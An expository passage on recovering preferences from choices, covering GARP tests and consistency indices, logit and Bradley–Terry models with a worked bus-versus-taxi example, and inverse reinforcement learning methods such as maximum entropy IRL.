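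Crawford and Tian simulated random shoppers, with prices varying about as much as they did in the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver-area households. With ten shopping trips, more than 90% of the shoppers passed GARP once there were nine goods. With 50 trips, 95% passed at 20 goods. So a supermarket record covering dozens of products will probably satisfy GARP whether or not the household is consistent. Random shoppers passed even more often when each new budget was set so that the shopper could just afford her previous basket, a common way of trying to sharpen the test. With ten goods and 20 trips, 97% passed under this design, compared with 77% when prices were random.

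Stronger assumptions restore some of the lost power. If the shopper's preferences within one group of goods do not depend on what she buys from other groups, GARP must hold within each group as well as overall. With 24 goods and ten trips, almost every random shopper passes the ordinary test, but at most 7% pass when the analyst divides the goods into six groups of four. However, a failure is then ambiguous, because the shopper may be consistent and the grouping wrong. Random spending is also a crude alternative to utility maximisation, because a test that rejects random shoppers could still pass people who follow a fixed habit or copy a neighbour.

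### How consistent people are

With only two goods and many crossing budget lines, the test has plenty of power. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used this design with 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account by choosing a spot on a line. The two accounts act as two goods, and the slope of the line sets their relative price, which changed at random from round to round. On one line in the instructions, participants could take 20 blue points and 41 red ones, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The computer picked one account with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it drew one round at random and paid one euro for every four points.

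In this design, every simulated random chooser violated GARP at least once. Among the real participants, 22.8% never did. Most of the others came fairly close, as the online appendix by Choi and colleagues shows:

| | Participants | Random choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Average CCEI | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| Share with a CCEI above 0.925 | more than half | about 5% |

The participants' average Houtman–Maks score was 22.4 out of 25, so dropping two or three choices was typically enough to make a record consistent. About 45% had a CCEI above 0.95, a threshold Varian once suggested for counting someone as close enough to a utility maximiser, though no theory singles out that number. Using two goods makes the test harder to pass by chance. Crawford and Tian estimate that about 60% of random choosers would pass in a similar experiment with 20 goods.

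In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley had a higher average CCEI, 0.954, even though they completed 50 rounds and so had more chances to choose inconsistently. They may have been better at the task, or they may have concentrated harder in a laboratory than the Dutch panel did at home.

In the Dutch data, people under 35 had an average CCEI of 0.920, and people aged 65 or over averaged 0.843. Participants with more education or higher incomes were also more consistent, and men were slightly more consistent than women. But scores varied much more within each group than between groups. Age, sex, education, income, occupation and household composition together explained only about 8% of the variation in a version of the score based on Varian's index.

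Choi and colleagues also found that, among people who handled their household's finances, scoring one standard deviation higher on consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after controlling for current income, education and family circumstances. The estimate was 18% in the main analysis of their 2013 working paper, based on 517 households (*p* = 0.017). Controlling for the household's income in earlier years hardly changed the result. The evidence was weaker when they measured wealth in euros instead of logarithms (*p* = 0.054), and when they measured consistency with Varian's index, the association was significant only at the 10% level. Even a firm correlation would not show that consistency had made anyone richer, because some unmeasured trait might help people both to save and to concentrate on an online task.

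A participant can score highly and still choose badly. Someone who put every point in the blue account in every round would have a perfect CCEI of 1. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points were more expensive, this person could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing red. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each participant's record, with the colours swapped, and tested the two together. Someone who cares only about the money should be equally consistent in the combined record, but the average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

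A low score also doesn't show why someone's choices were inconsistent. People may misclick, miscalculate, or follow a simple rule that produces a cycle, although other simple rules produce perfectly consistent choices. Their tastes or their point of comparison may also change during the experiment. Choi and colleagues describe inconsistent participants as "wasting" part of their earnings, but this fits only some of these explanations. For example, our shopper wasted nothing if she stopped liking apples between trips 1 and 3.

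### Differences too small to notice

Another explanation is that people have stable preferences but overlook small differences. Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, assumes that a person may choose *x* as long as no other option on the menu is better by more than some threshold:

*u*(*x*) + δ(*y*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every option *y* on the menu

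The threshold δ(*y*) is never negative and can vary from one option to another. For a person with such thresholds, indifference need not be transitive. She might not notice the difference between 1 kg and 1.05 kg of apples, or between 1.05 kg and 1.1 kg, but notice the difference between 1 kg and 1.1 kg. Dziewulski proves, under mild technical conditions, that a utility function and thresholds of this kind fit the data exactly when the strict revealed preferences alone form no cycle. This condition allows cycles that mix weak and strict preferences, which GARP forbids.

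The analyst must also decide what the person would notice. Choosing *x* reveals a strict preference over *y* only if the menu also contained something noticeably better than *y*. Suppose our shopper notices that one basket is larger than another only if it holds more than 25% more of everything. On trip 1, her €10 could have bought at most 25% more than basket 3 in the same proportions, which is 2.5 kg of apples and 5 kg of pears. She would not have noticed the difference, so buying basket 1 no longer reveals a strict preference over basket 3. Likewise, buying basket 3 on trip 3 no longer reveals a strict preference over basket 1, so the cycle disappears.

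Any smaller threshold would leave the cycle in place, so 1.25 is the critical ratio. Its reciprocal, 0.8, is her CCEI. Dziewulski proved in 2020 that this relationship always holds, which gives the index a psychological meaning. A CCEI of 0.88, about the Dutch average, corresponds to overlooking increases of up to roughly 14%. That seems possible for someone dragging a pointer along a line. But a tenth of the Dutch participants scored 0.676 or less, and they would have had to overlook increases of 48% or more. Poor perception seems unlikely to fully explain their choices.

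They might have noticed the differences and not cared. Someone who stops looking once an option is good enough makes choices that fit the same condition, and Dziewulski shows that the two explanations are indistinguishable in ordinary budget problems. Some independent evidence shows that people fall short of their own standards. In an experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, 90% of participants said they wanted to follow the rule against choosing a lottery when another offered unambiguously better odds, and 85% of those participants broke it at least once.

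If Dziewulski's model is right, inconsistent choices can still provide information about preferences, because every strict revealed preference that remains, and every chain of them, gives the true ranking of two options. An analyst can use these rankings to constrain the utility function, though less tightly than if the person always picked the best option.

### Afriat's test as inverse reinforcement learning

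*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) points out that research on revealed preference has mostly been about testing consistency, and much less about recovering the utility function. Krishnamurthy uses Afriat's theorem for both and treats it as a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Most IRL methods assume that the agent is maximising something and estimate what it is, whereas Krishnamurthy's approach tests that assumption first.

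The main application is to military radar. Suppose an observer flies several drones past an unfamiliar radar to find out whether it is deciding for itself where to look. Manoeuvring the drones changes how precisely the radar can predict each one's position. Krishnamurthy treats this precision as the price of tracking the drone, the share of time the radar spends on each drone as the quantity bought, and a limit on average precision as the budget. If the recorded data satisfy GARP, the radar behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, and the observer can construct candidate functions from the inequalities.

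Because many utility functions fit, the prediction for new prices is a range containing every response that could be added to the record without violating GARP. In the fruit example, the prediction from trips 1 and 2 is that the shopper will buy more than 3⅓ kg of apples on trip 3. An analyst who needs a single utility function can take a solution from the middle of the range that the inequalities allow.

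The method also works when the budget is not a straight line, for example because a shop gives bulk discounts. Let *g*ₜ(*x*) measure how far basket *x* would have exceeded the budget on trip *t*, so that it is zero for the basket she bought and negative for baskets that would have left something over. The analyst replaces the difference in cost with *g*ₜ throughout. Buying *x*ₜ reveals a preference over *x*ₛ if *g*ₜ(*x*ₛ) ≤ 0, and the utility function becomes

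*U*(*x*) = the smallest value, over all trips *t*, of *u*ₜ + λₜ*g*ₜ(*x*)

Krishnamurthy takes this extension from the economists Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli. It requires the analyst to know each budget, and *g*ₜ must be continuous and rise with every good. The resulting utility function need not be concave. Several limits can apply at once, such as money and time. *g*ₜ then measures whichever limit the basket exceeds most.

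Errors in the record are a more serious difficulty, because a cycle might come from a faulty measurement. Suppose the kitchen scales that recorded the shopper's fruit were unreliable. Krishnamurthy adds an allowance *T*, in euros, to every difference in cost and looks for the smallest value that gives the inequalities a solution:

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ(*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ + *T*)

For the three trips, the smallest allowance is €2, because each of the two conflicting baskets was €2 cheaper than the other when the other was bought. If the quantities she really bought fit a utility function, the required allowance cannot exceed the largest distortion that the errors caused in any cost comparison. The analyst never observes that distortion but can simulate it if the distribution of the errors is known. The test rejects utility maximisation if the simulated distortion reaches €2 in no more than, say,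 5% of runs. A true utility maximiser then has at most a 5% chance of failing. Passing is weaker evidence, since large errors can hide a real inconsistency.

An observer who controls the prices can reduce the chance that an agent who maximises nothing will pass the test. Krishnamurthy describes an algorithm that does this by adjusting the prices step by step, using noisy measurements of the agent's responses. The drone operator can fly new manoeuvres for this purpose, but an economist working from old receipts is limited to the prices the shops charged.

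## Fitting weights to one-off choices

Few real choice records satisfy GARP perfectly, and those that do are usually consistent with a range of exchange rates. To get a single rate, analysts fit a random utility model.

Suppose commuters choose each morning between a bus and a taxi. The analyst knows both fares, both travel times and the mood each commuter expects to arrive in, which she rated beforehand on a ten-point scale. The weights are −0.20 per dollar, −0.08 per minute and 0.50 per mood point. A minute is therefore worth 0.08/0.20 of a dollar, or $24 an hour, and a mood point is worth $2.50. On one menu the taxi costs $10 more than the bus, saves 30 minutes and adds one mood point, so its advantage in utility is

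(−0.20 × 10) + (0.08 × 30) + (0.50 × 1) = 0.9

If nothing else mattered, everyone with these weights would take the taxi. Some take the bus anyway, perhaps because a friend is on it, so the analyst adds a random term ε to the weighted sum *V* for each option *j*:

*U*ⱼ = *V*ⱼ + εⱼ

Psychologists have usually read the random term as real randomness in the person. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) contrasts this with McFadden's reading, in which the term stands only for what the analyst doesn't know. McFadden (1976) pointed out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the two readings are formally equivalent when each person chooses once. If 71% of a crowd take the taxi, each commuter may have had a 71% chance of taking it, or 71% of them may firmly prefer it.

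### From utilities to probabilities

A commuter takes the taxi unless the bus's random term beats the taxi's by more than 0.9. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the random terms. Thurstone used the normal distribution in 1927, which leads to a model called probit. McFadden used the extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which

probability that ε is below *y* = exp(−*e*^(−*y*))

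This choice gives a simple formula for any number of options. Write *t* for *e*^(−*y*), where *y* is the random term of option *i*. Option *i* beats option *j* if εⱼ is below *y* + *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ, which has probability

exp(−*t* × *e*^(*V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ))

The random terms are independent, so the chance that option *i* beats all its rivals is the product of these probabilities. We then have to average over the possible values of *t*. When ε has the extreme-value distribution, *t* has the density exp(−*t*) on the positive numbers, which is the same expression with *j* = *i*. Multiplying everything together gives exp(−*tS*), where *S* is the sum of *e*^(*V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ) over all the options, including *i*. The integral of exp(−*tS*) from zero to infinity is 1/*S*, so

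probability of choosing *i* = *e*^*V*ᵢ / (sum of *e*^*V*ⱼ over all options on the menu)

Economists call this the logit model, and computer scientists call the formula softmax. Only differences in utility matter, so we can set the bus's utility to 0 and the taxi's to 0.9. The probability of choosing the taxi is then 2.46/(2.46 + 1), or 0.71. Rawat and Rust derive the same formula for sequences of choices, with each action's long-run value in place of *V*.

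Lecture notes from EPFL derive the formula differently. The best of several options with extreme-value terms behaves like a single option whose utility is the logarithm of the sum of *e*^*V* over those options. Any menu therefore reduces to a choice between one option and the best of the rest. Rodríguez explains that with two options, the difference between the random terms follows the logistic distribution, so the model is ordinary logistic regression.

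Nothing about commuters suggests that their unseen reasons follow this distribution. McFadden proved that, if the random terms are independent and identically distributed, no other distribution yields the formula. He acknowledged that the formula was appealing partly for its computational advantages.

### Finding the weights

The share who take the taxi on one menu fixes only one number, the total advantage of 0.9, which many combinations of weights could produce. The analyst needs menus that differ. Suppose 1,000 commuters face each of these four:

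| Taxi's extra cost | Minutes saved | Extra mood points | Commuters who take the taxi | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 | 1 | 711 | 0.9 |
| $10 | 30 | 0 | 599 | 0.4 |
| $15 | 30 | 1 | 475 | −0.1 |
| $10 | 20 | 1 | 525 | 0.1 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of people who took the taxi to people who took the bus, and in a logit model they equal the taxi's advantage in utility. Removing the mood point lowers them by 0.5, which is the weight on mood. Adding $5 to the fare lowers them by 1.0, or 0.20 per dollar. Cutting the time saved by ten minutes lowers them by 0.8, or 0.08 per minute.

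In most real data nearly every menu is different, so there are no shares to compare. The analyst instead looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. For any trial weights *w*, the log-likelihood is

log *L*(*w*) = the sum, over all recorded choices, of the logarithm of the probability of the option chosen

At the true weights, each taxi ride on the first menu adds ln 0.71, or −0.34, to the log-likelihood, and each bus ride adds ln 0.29, or −1.24. A computer starts from a guess, often zero for every weight, and calculates the probability of every option on every menu. It then compares the total for each feature across the chosen options with the total expected under those probabilities. With zero weights, half the commuters should take the taxi on each menu, saving 55,000 minutes in total compared with taking the bus. The actual choices saved 64,050 minutes. The computer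 adjusts all the weights together and repeats the calculation until the predicted and actual totals agree for dollars, minutes and mood points. At that point, no small change in the weights can raise the likelihood.

When utility is a weighted sum, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum. But if two features always move together, different weights may fit the choices equally well. The more sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak, the more precise the estimates are. For these 4,000 choices, the standard error is about 0.02 for the weight on money, 0.007 for time and 0.09 for mood, and the weight on mood is the least certain relative to its size.

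### Options compared in pairs

When people compare options two at a time, the logit formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each option has a positive score *s*, and

probability of choosing *i* over *j* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

The score is *e*^*V*, so the taxi scores 2.46 and the bus 1. The analyst can estimate a separate score for each option without measuring any features, or make the logarithm of the score a weighted sum of features as before.

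*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) began with a conference question about why anyone would choose this model over Thurstone's. It collects derivations of the formula, including ones from maximum entropy and PageRank. In one of the oldest, from 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce used no random terms and instead required the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are available. The logit formula follows from this requirement, so a person can derive it without assuming hidden utilities.

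If commuters choose the taxi over the bus at odds of 2.46 to 1 and the bus over cycling at 2 to 1, the logit formula predicts that they will choose the taxi over cycling at 4.92 to 1, which means 83% of them. A result by McFadden and Marcel Richter shows how much of this follows from assuming only that every commuter ranks the three options. Anyone who ranks the taxi above the bus and the bus above cycling must rank the taxi above cycling. The shares for the first two comparisons are 71% and 67%, so at least 38% of commuters must hold both preferences. Rankings alone therefore allow any figure from 38% to 100%, and assuming the extreme-value curve narrows that range to 83%.

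### What the size of the weights means

Doubling all three weights gives −0.40, −0.16 and 1.00. Time is still worth $24 an hour and a mood point $2.50, but the taxi's advantage rises to 1.8 and its probability to 0.86. At ten times the original weights, almost everyone takes the taxi, and with all the weights at zero, commuters split evenly on every menu.

Commuters with doubled weights may care twice as much or choose twice as consistently, and we can't tell which from their choices. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire writes the formula with a scale parameter μ that multiplies every utility, so a large μ means little randomness. Only the product of μ and each weight affects the probabilities, and analysts normally set μ to 1 and estimate the weights. The size of a fitted weight therefore reflects both how much people care and how consistently they choose.

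The random term's standard deviation is always 1.28 in the model's units. That is equivalent to $6.40 with the original weights and $3.20 with doubled weights, so doubling the weights makes unseen reasons matter half as much relative to fares.

This affects comparisons between groups. If older commuters have a mood weight of 0.25 and younger ones 0.50, the older group may care less about mood or choose less predictably. If the older group's weights on money and time are also half as large, the two groups have the same exchange rates and differ only in predictability. Bierlaire also warns that the scale exists even though the data cannot reveal it, which matters when someone applies the model to a particular context. Someone filling in a survey might be more careful than someone running for a bus. Weights from the survey could then give the right value of time but overpredict how many commuters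 will take the taxi.

### When the analyst leaves out a feature

Suppose every taxi saves 30 minutes and adds one mood point, and the analyst did not ask about mood. Fares vary, so the estimated weight on money is still −0.20. But the taxi's other advantages are worth 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.9 in utility, and the model attributes all of this to the 30 minutes saved. Each minute gets a weight of 2.9/30, or 0.097, so time appears to be worth $29 an hour when the true figure is $24. The model still predicts these commuters' choices well, and more data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

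If the time saved varies from trip to trip, the analyst can add a constant to every taxi's utility. The constant absorbs the mood point, which is the same whether the taxi saves 10 minutes or 40, and the estimated value of time returns to $24. If mood improves more on trips that save more time, a constant doesn't help, and the analyst has to measure mood.

Leaving out a feature that is unrelated to the others shrinks the weights almost in proportion. Suppose the weather adds 2 to the taxi's utility on half of the mornings and subtracts 2 on the rest, whatever the fares and times. If the analyst ignores the weather, it becomes part of the noise. The taxi's share on the first menu falls from 71% to 60%, and across the four menus the weights shrink to less than half their size, at about −0.088, −0.036 and 0.23. Their ratios barely change, so time still appears to be worth about $24 an hour and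 a mood point about $2.60. Missing an important feature that varies independently is therefore much less damaging than missing a minor one that always comes with speed.

If the data includes only some people, the fitted weights can be biased in the same way as when a feature is missing. A taxi company's app records only people who opened it, and they are more likely than others to have reasons for wanting a taxi that the data doesn't show. The economist James Heckman studied this problem in wage data, since researchers observe wages only for people who have jobs. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, the bias is the same as from an omitted variable, and Heckman corrected for it by estimating that variable from a model of who has a job and including it in the wage equation.

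### Curves and differences between people

The weighted sum assumes that a minute is worth the same on a short trip as on a long one. One alternative is to use the logarithm of travel time, with a weight of, say, −3.2. Time is then worth $24 an hour on a 40-minute trip, $48 on a 20-minute trip and $12 on an 80-minute trip. EPFL's *Logit with multiple alternatives* points out that such a model is still linear in the weights, so the fitting method does not change. It gives another example, disposable income, which is calculated by subtracting a subsistence amount for each household member before multiplying by a weight. An analyst who reports an exchange rate from a curved utility function has to say where on the curve it applies.

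Commuters also differ from one another. If the differences follow age or income, the analyst can let the weights depend on these. For differences that nobody has measured, NYU Stern's *Modeling Heterogeneity* distinguishes two approaches. Latent-class models assume a few types of people, each with its own weights, and estimate the weights and the size of each type. Mixed logit assumes that weights vary continuously, for example along a bell curve, and estimates the centre and spread. The probability of a choice is then the logit probability averaged over the population:

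probability of choosing *i* = ∫ *P*ᵢ(*w*) *g*(*w*) d*w*

where *P*ᵢ(*w*) is the logit probability for a person with weights *w*, and *g* describes how common those weights are. In 1976 McFadden listed it as an unsolved problem to find a plausible *g* that would give a convenient formula. Analysts now mostly do without one. They draw many sets of weights at random from a trial version of *g*, average the resulting probabilities, and adjust *g* to raise the likelihood.

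Repeated choices by the same people help a great deal in distinguishing randomness in each person's choices from differences between people. Two commuters who each toss a coin every morning to choose between the taxi and the bus produce the same 50% share as one who always takes the taxi and one who always takes the bus. Observing 20 choices by each commuter would show which case it is.

Averaging people's values of time gives a different answer from dividing their average weights. If two commuters both put a weight of −0.08 on a minute, but one has a money weight of −0.10 per dollar and the other −0.30, their time is worth $48 and $16 an hour. The average is $32, but dividing the average weights gives $24. If some people in the fitted population have a money weight close to zero, the average value of time can become absurdly large. Some analysts avoid this by giving everyone the same money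 weight, which is convenient but hard to believe when the population includes both rich and poor people.

### Small samples

With only 100 choices on each of the four menus, the standard error of the mood weight rises to about 0.28, so the data would be compatible with any weight from roughly zero to 1. With very few choices, the fit can fail altogether. If ten commuters all take a taxi that is faster and more expensive, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on time grows, so no finite weight fits best. A Bradley–Terry score has the same problem when an option wins every comparison.

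A prior, meaning a distribution of plausible weights set before looking at the choices, prevents this. Suppose earlier surveys suggest a mood weight of 0.30, with the same uncertainty of 0.28. Combining this with an estimate of 0.50 gives about 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.20. With 4,000 choices, the same prior would move the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.48. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) takes this approach to inferring preferences from behaviour, with a prior on both the person's rewards and the policy. The result is a distribution over reward functions, which shows how much uncertainty remains. Mixed logit can do something similar for individuals by using the population distribution of weights as the prior for each commuter.

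The prior may be wrong, and in a small sample it can determine the result. An analyst can repeat the fit with a different prior and report how much the exchange rates change.

### Similar options and the second bus

Luce's requirement about odds is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. When it holds, an analyst can forecast the share of a new railway by adding one term to the denominator of the logit formula. In a well-known case where it fails, the bus company paints half its buses red and the other half blue, and commuters don't care about the colour. The taxi should keep its 71% share. But the formula treats red and blue buses as separate options, each with a utility of 0, so the taxi's predicted share falls to 2.46/(2.46 + 1 + 1), or 55%.

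The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. McFadden's version uses a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. If people are evenly split between the pony and either bicycle, about half should still take the pony when both bicycles are on offer, whereas the logit model gives each option a third. McFadden showed that the same problem affects any model in which the probabilities depend only on the average utility of each option. An even split in every pair means that the three averages are equal, so the model has to predict equal thirds. Replacing the extreme-value curve with independent normal terms would not help, because the model would still lack information about which options are alike.

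In *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, Hausman and Wise (1978) called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". They let the random terms be correlated, so a commuter's unseen reason for liking the red bus can also apply to the blue one. Computing was a serious obstacle at the time, and two years earlier McFadden had judged a model of this kind impractical for more than four options.

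Mixed logit gets a similar result from differences in taste. Suppose the taxi's advantage is 3 for 70% of commuters and −1.75 for the other 30%. The taxi's overall share is again 71%, but adding the second bus now lowers it only to 66%, because most commuters' preferences are so strong that a second bus changes their choices little. Luce's rule still holds for each commuter's odds but no longer for the population's shares. The more tastes differ relative to the random terms, the closer the taxi's share stays to 71%. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that data pooled across people can show which tastes go together only if the data include menus of three or more options.

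### Fitting a neural network to purchases

When a shopper chooses how many kilos of apples and pears to buy, there are too many possible baskets for the analyst to list. Afriat's construction works here only if the recorded purchases satisfy GARP. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (2025) presents the PEARL (Preference Extraction and Reward Learning) algorithm, which searches for the utility function of a given form that comes closest to rationalising the purchases.

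PEARL measures in money how closely a trial utility function fits a shopper's choices. For each shopping trip, it finds the cheapest basket that would have been at least as good, under that function, as the one she bought, and compares its cost with what she spent. If the function is right and she shops well, the two amounts are equal. Training adjusts the function to minimize the sum of the absolute gaps.

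The first two trips of the fruit shopper show how this works. She spent €10 on 4 kg of apples and 2 kg of pears when apples cost €2 and pears €1, and €10 on 5 kg of each when both cost €1. With *a* for kilos of apples and *b* for kilos of pears, three trial functions give these gaps:

| Trial utility function | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | €4 | €0 | €4 |
| 2*a* + *b* | €0 | €2.50 | €2.50 |
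| The smaller of 2*a* + *b* − 10 and *a* + *b* − 6 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

If she cared only about total weight, she could have got her 6 kg on trip 1 by buying only pears for €6, so the first function leaves a gap of €4. The third function, one of those that Afriat's inequalities produced, leaves no gap. A constant function does very badly, because an empty basket would be as good as any other and the gap would be everything she spent. Her third trip creates a cycle, so no function that rises with both fruits can then bring the total gap to zero, but PEARL can still search for the smallest total.

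Instead of a formula with a few weights, PEARL can use an Input-Concave Neural Network. The function it computes can take many shapes but is always concave in the quantities. Afriat's theorem suggests that this restriction rules out little, since a concave function fits any finite record that passes GARP. Concavity also makes the cheapest basket much easier to compute. The network can represent goods that people use together or instead of one another, so it can predict how a tax on one good would change purchases of another. It does not give each good a single weight, because the exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of two slopes and can be different for every basket.

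The tests used synthetic purchases generated from a known utility function. PEARL had smaller errors than a set of regression methods that predict purchases directly, without assuming that shoppers maximise utility. This was true both on clean data and on data with random noise added. The results are good evidence that the training works and tolerates moderate errors in the data. They are weak evidence about real shoppers, because the simulated shoppers really were maximising a utility function, an assumption built into PEARL but not into the regressions. The paper discusses real-world data but reports no results on it.

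It also describes PEARL as the only algorithm its developers know of that can recover the best-rationalising utility function of a specified form. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) had a closely related aim, to learn a utility function from a consumer's purchases and use it to predict later ones, but it covered only linear functions and sums of a separate concave function for each good. With such a sum, an extra kilo of pears is worth the same however many apples the shopper already has. PEARL's network removes this restriction.

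## Fitting rewards to sequences of choices

A logit model treats each choice as complete in itself. That suits a commuter choosing between a bus and a taxi, but not a student deciding whether to study. Suppose studying tonight costs her 3 units of utility and brings her 5 next period, when she takes a test, while resting brings her nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, studying is better than resting by

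−3 + (0.9 × 5) = 1.5

and the logit formula gives her an 82% chance of studying.

An analyst who fits a one-off model to many such nights will give studying a utility of 1.5 and conclude that she enjoys it. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to include the test and decide how heavily she discounts it. If the analyst knows that the test is worth 5 to her but assumes a discount factor of 0.5, the test is worth 2.5 tonight, and studying seems to cost only 1. All three rows of this table fit her behaviour perfectly:

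| Assumed discount factor | Inferred reward of studying | Predicted chance of studying if the teacher cancels the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-off fit) | +1.5 | 82% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.9 (correct) | −3 | 5% |

The predictions differ only when something changes, and by then the analyst may already have given bad advice.

### Values that include the future

Economists and computer scientists describe such problems as Markov decision processes. Each consists of a set of situations, the actions open in each situation, a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*), a discount factor β, and the probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s*′. These probabilities may depend on the past only through the current situation. If three earlier evenings of study make studying tonight more useful, the description of tonight's situation has to include them.

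Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the long-run value of an action and *V*(*s*) the value of being in a situation. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, links them:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (sum over *s*′ of *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′))

*V*(*s*) = the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*) over the actions open in *s*

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the situation it leads to, assuming the chooser acts optimally from then on. *V* depends on *Q* and *Q* depends on *V*, so a computer starts from a guess and applies the equations repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most β. Halving the error takes at most seven rounds when β is 0.9, but can take about 6,900 when β is 0.9999. A faster method, policy iteration, needs only a few rounds, but each round solves a system with one equation per situation, and the work grows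 with the cube of the number of situations.

Under the Bellman equation the student studies every night, so a single night off would have a probability of zero. Adding an extreme-value random term to each action, as in the logit model, gives the soft Bellman equation. If the random terms average zero and have the usual scale, the first line stays the same and the second becomes

*V*(*s*) = log(sum over *a* of *e*^*Q*(*s*, *a*))

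The probability of an action is then *e*^(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)), the logit formula applied to long-run values. For the student, *V* is log(*e*^1.5 + *e*^0), or 1.70. This is 0.20 more than the value of studying, because she can rest on nights when she has an unusually good reason to.

### The first two algorithms

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the observed expert always takes the best action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the expert's action must then lead to situations at least as valuable, on average, as those following any other action. Once the policy is known, the value of each situation is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so these conditions are linear inequalities in those rewards.

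A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities. Ng and Russell therefore look for rewards that maximize the gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best action, summed over all situations. They cap the size of each reward and subtract a penalty for the total size, which pushes most rewards to zero. A standard linear programming solver finds a single reward function in one run, using one inequality for each situation and alternative action.

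Suppose the student studies every night, the reward for resting is fixed at 0, and no reward may exceed 5. Without the penalty, the gap to maximise is the reward for studying plus 0.9 times the reward for passing the test. The solver sets both rewards to 5, so studying appears as pleasant as the cap allows. The penalty makes this worse because discounting gives the reward for passing less weight, so it is the first to fall to zero as the penalty grows. The method selects the rewards that make her choice most clear-cut, which may not be her real rewards.

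In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) pursue the easier goal of matching the expert's performance. They assume reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's long-run value is then the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals. Two policies with the same totals are equally good whatever the weights, so a machine that matches the expert's totals does as well as the expert.

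The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy and calculates its feature totals. It then finds weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list of candidates. It repeats these steps until the margin is small enough. The user can pick one candidate or mix several, choosing one at random at the start of each run.

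Suppose the features for the student are studying and passing. Her average totals are then 0.82 and 0.9 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74. Starting from a policy of never studying, the algorithm gives both features positive weights, finds that always studying is the best policy under those weights, and stops. A mixture of always studying (82%) and never studying (18%) matches her totals exactly. This mixture reproduces her average behaviour, but the weight on studying has the wrong sign.

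The number of rounds needed depends on the number of features, not the number of situations, although each round requires solving a complete decision problem. Abbeel and Ng also prove how many recorded sequences are enough. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the highest possible total reward, their formula gives about 12,000 sequences for 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer may be enough in practice.

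### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of policies can produce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the observed totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. They measure spread by entropy, the average of −log *P* over all paths, which is highest when every path is equally likely. If *f* stands for a path's feature totals and *w* for the weights, and each action has a certain outcome, the solution is

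probability of a path ∝ *e*^(*w* · *f*)

The computer finds the weights by repeating two passes through the decision problem. The backward pass starts at the destination and adds up *e*^reward over every path from each situation to the destination. These sums give the probability of each action. The forward pass follows those probabilities from the starting point and counts the expected visits to each situation. The computer then compares the expected feature totals with the observed ones and adjusts the weights, as it did for dollars, minutes and mood in the logit model. The result is a set of weights and a probability for every path. The method requires a list of all situations and their transition probabilities, and it has to redo both passes after each adjustment.

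Modeling whole paths instead of individual turns can change the predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves by its own road, and the other two share a first road before they split. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version of IRL compares only the best continuation after each turn, so it gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others one quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw, since equally good routes should be equally likely. But if the two routes that share a road are nearly identical, they are like the red and blue buses, and one half may be a more accurate probability for the separate route.

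They tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The model used 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and a map of over 300,000 road segments. On trips not used for fitting, the predicted route shared an average of 79% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72% for a model that always chose the fastest route. The overlap was at least 90% on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model.

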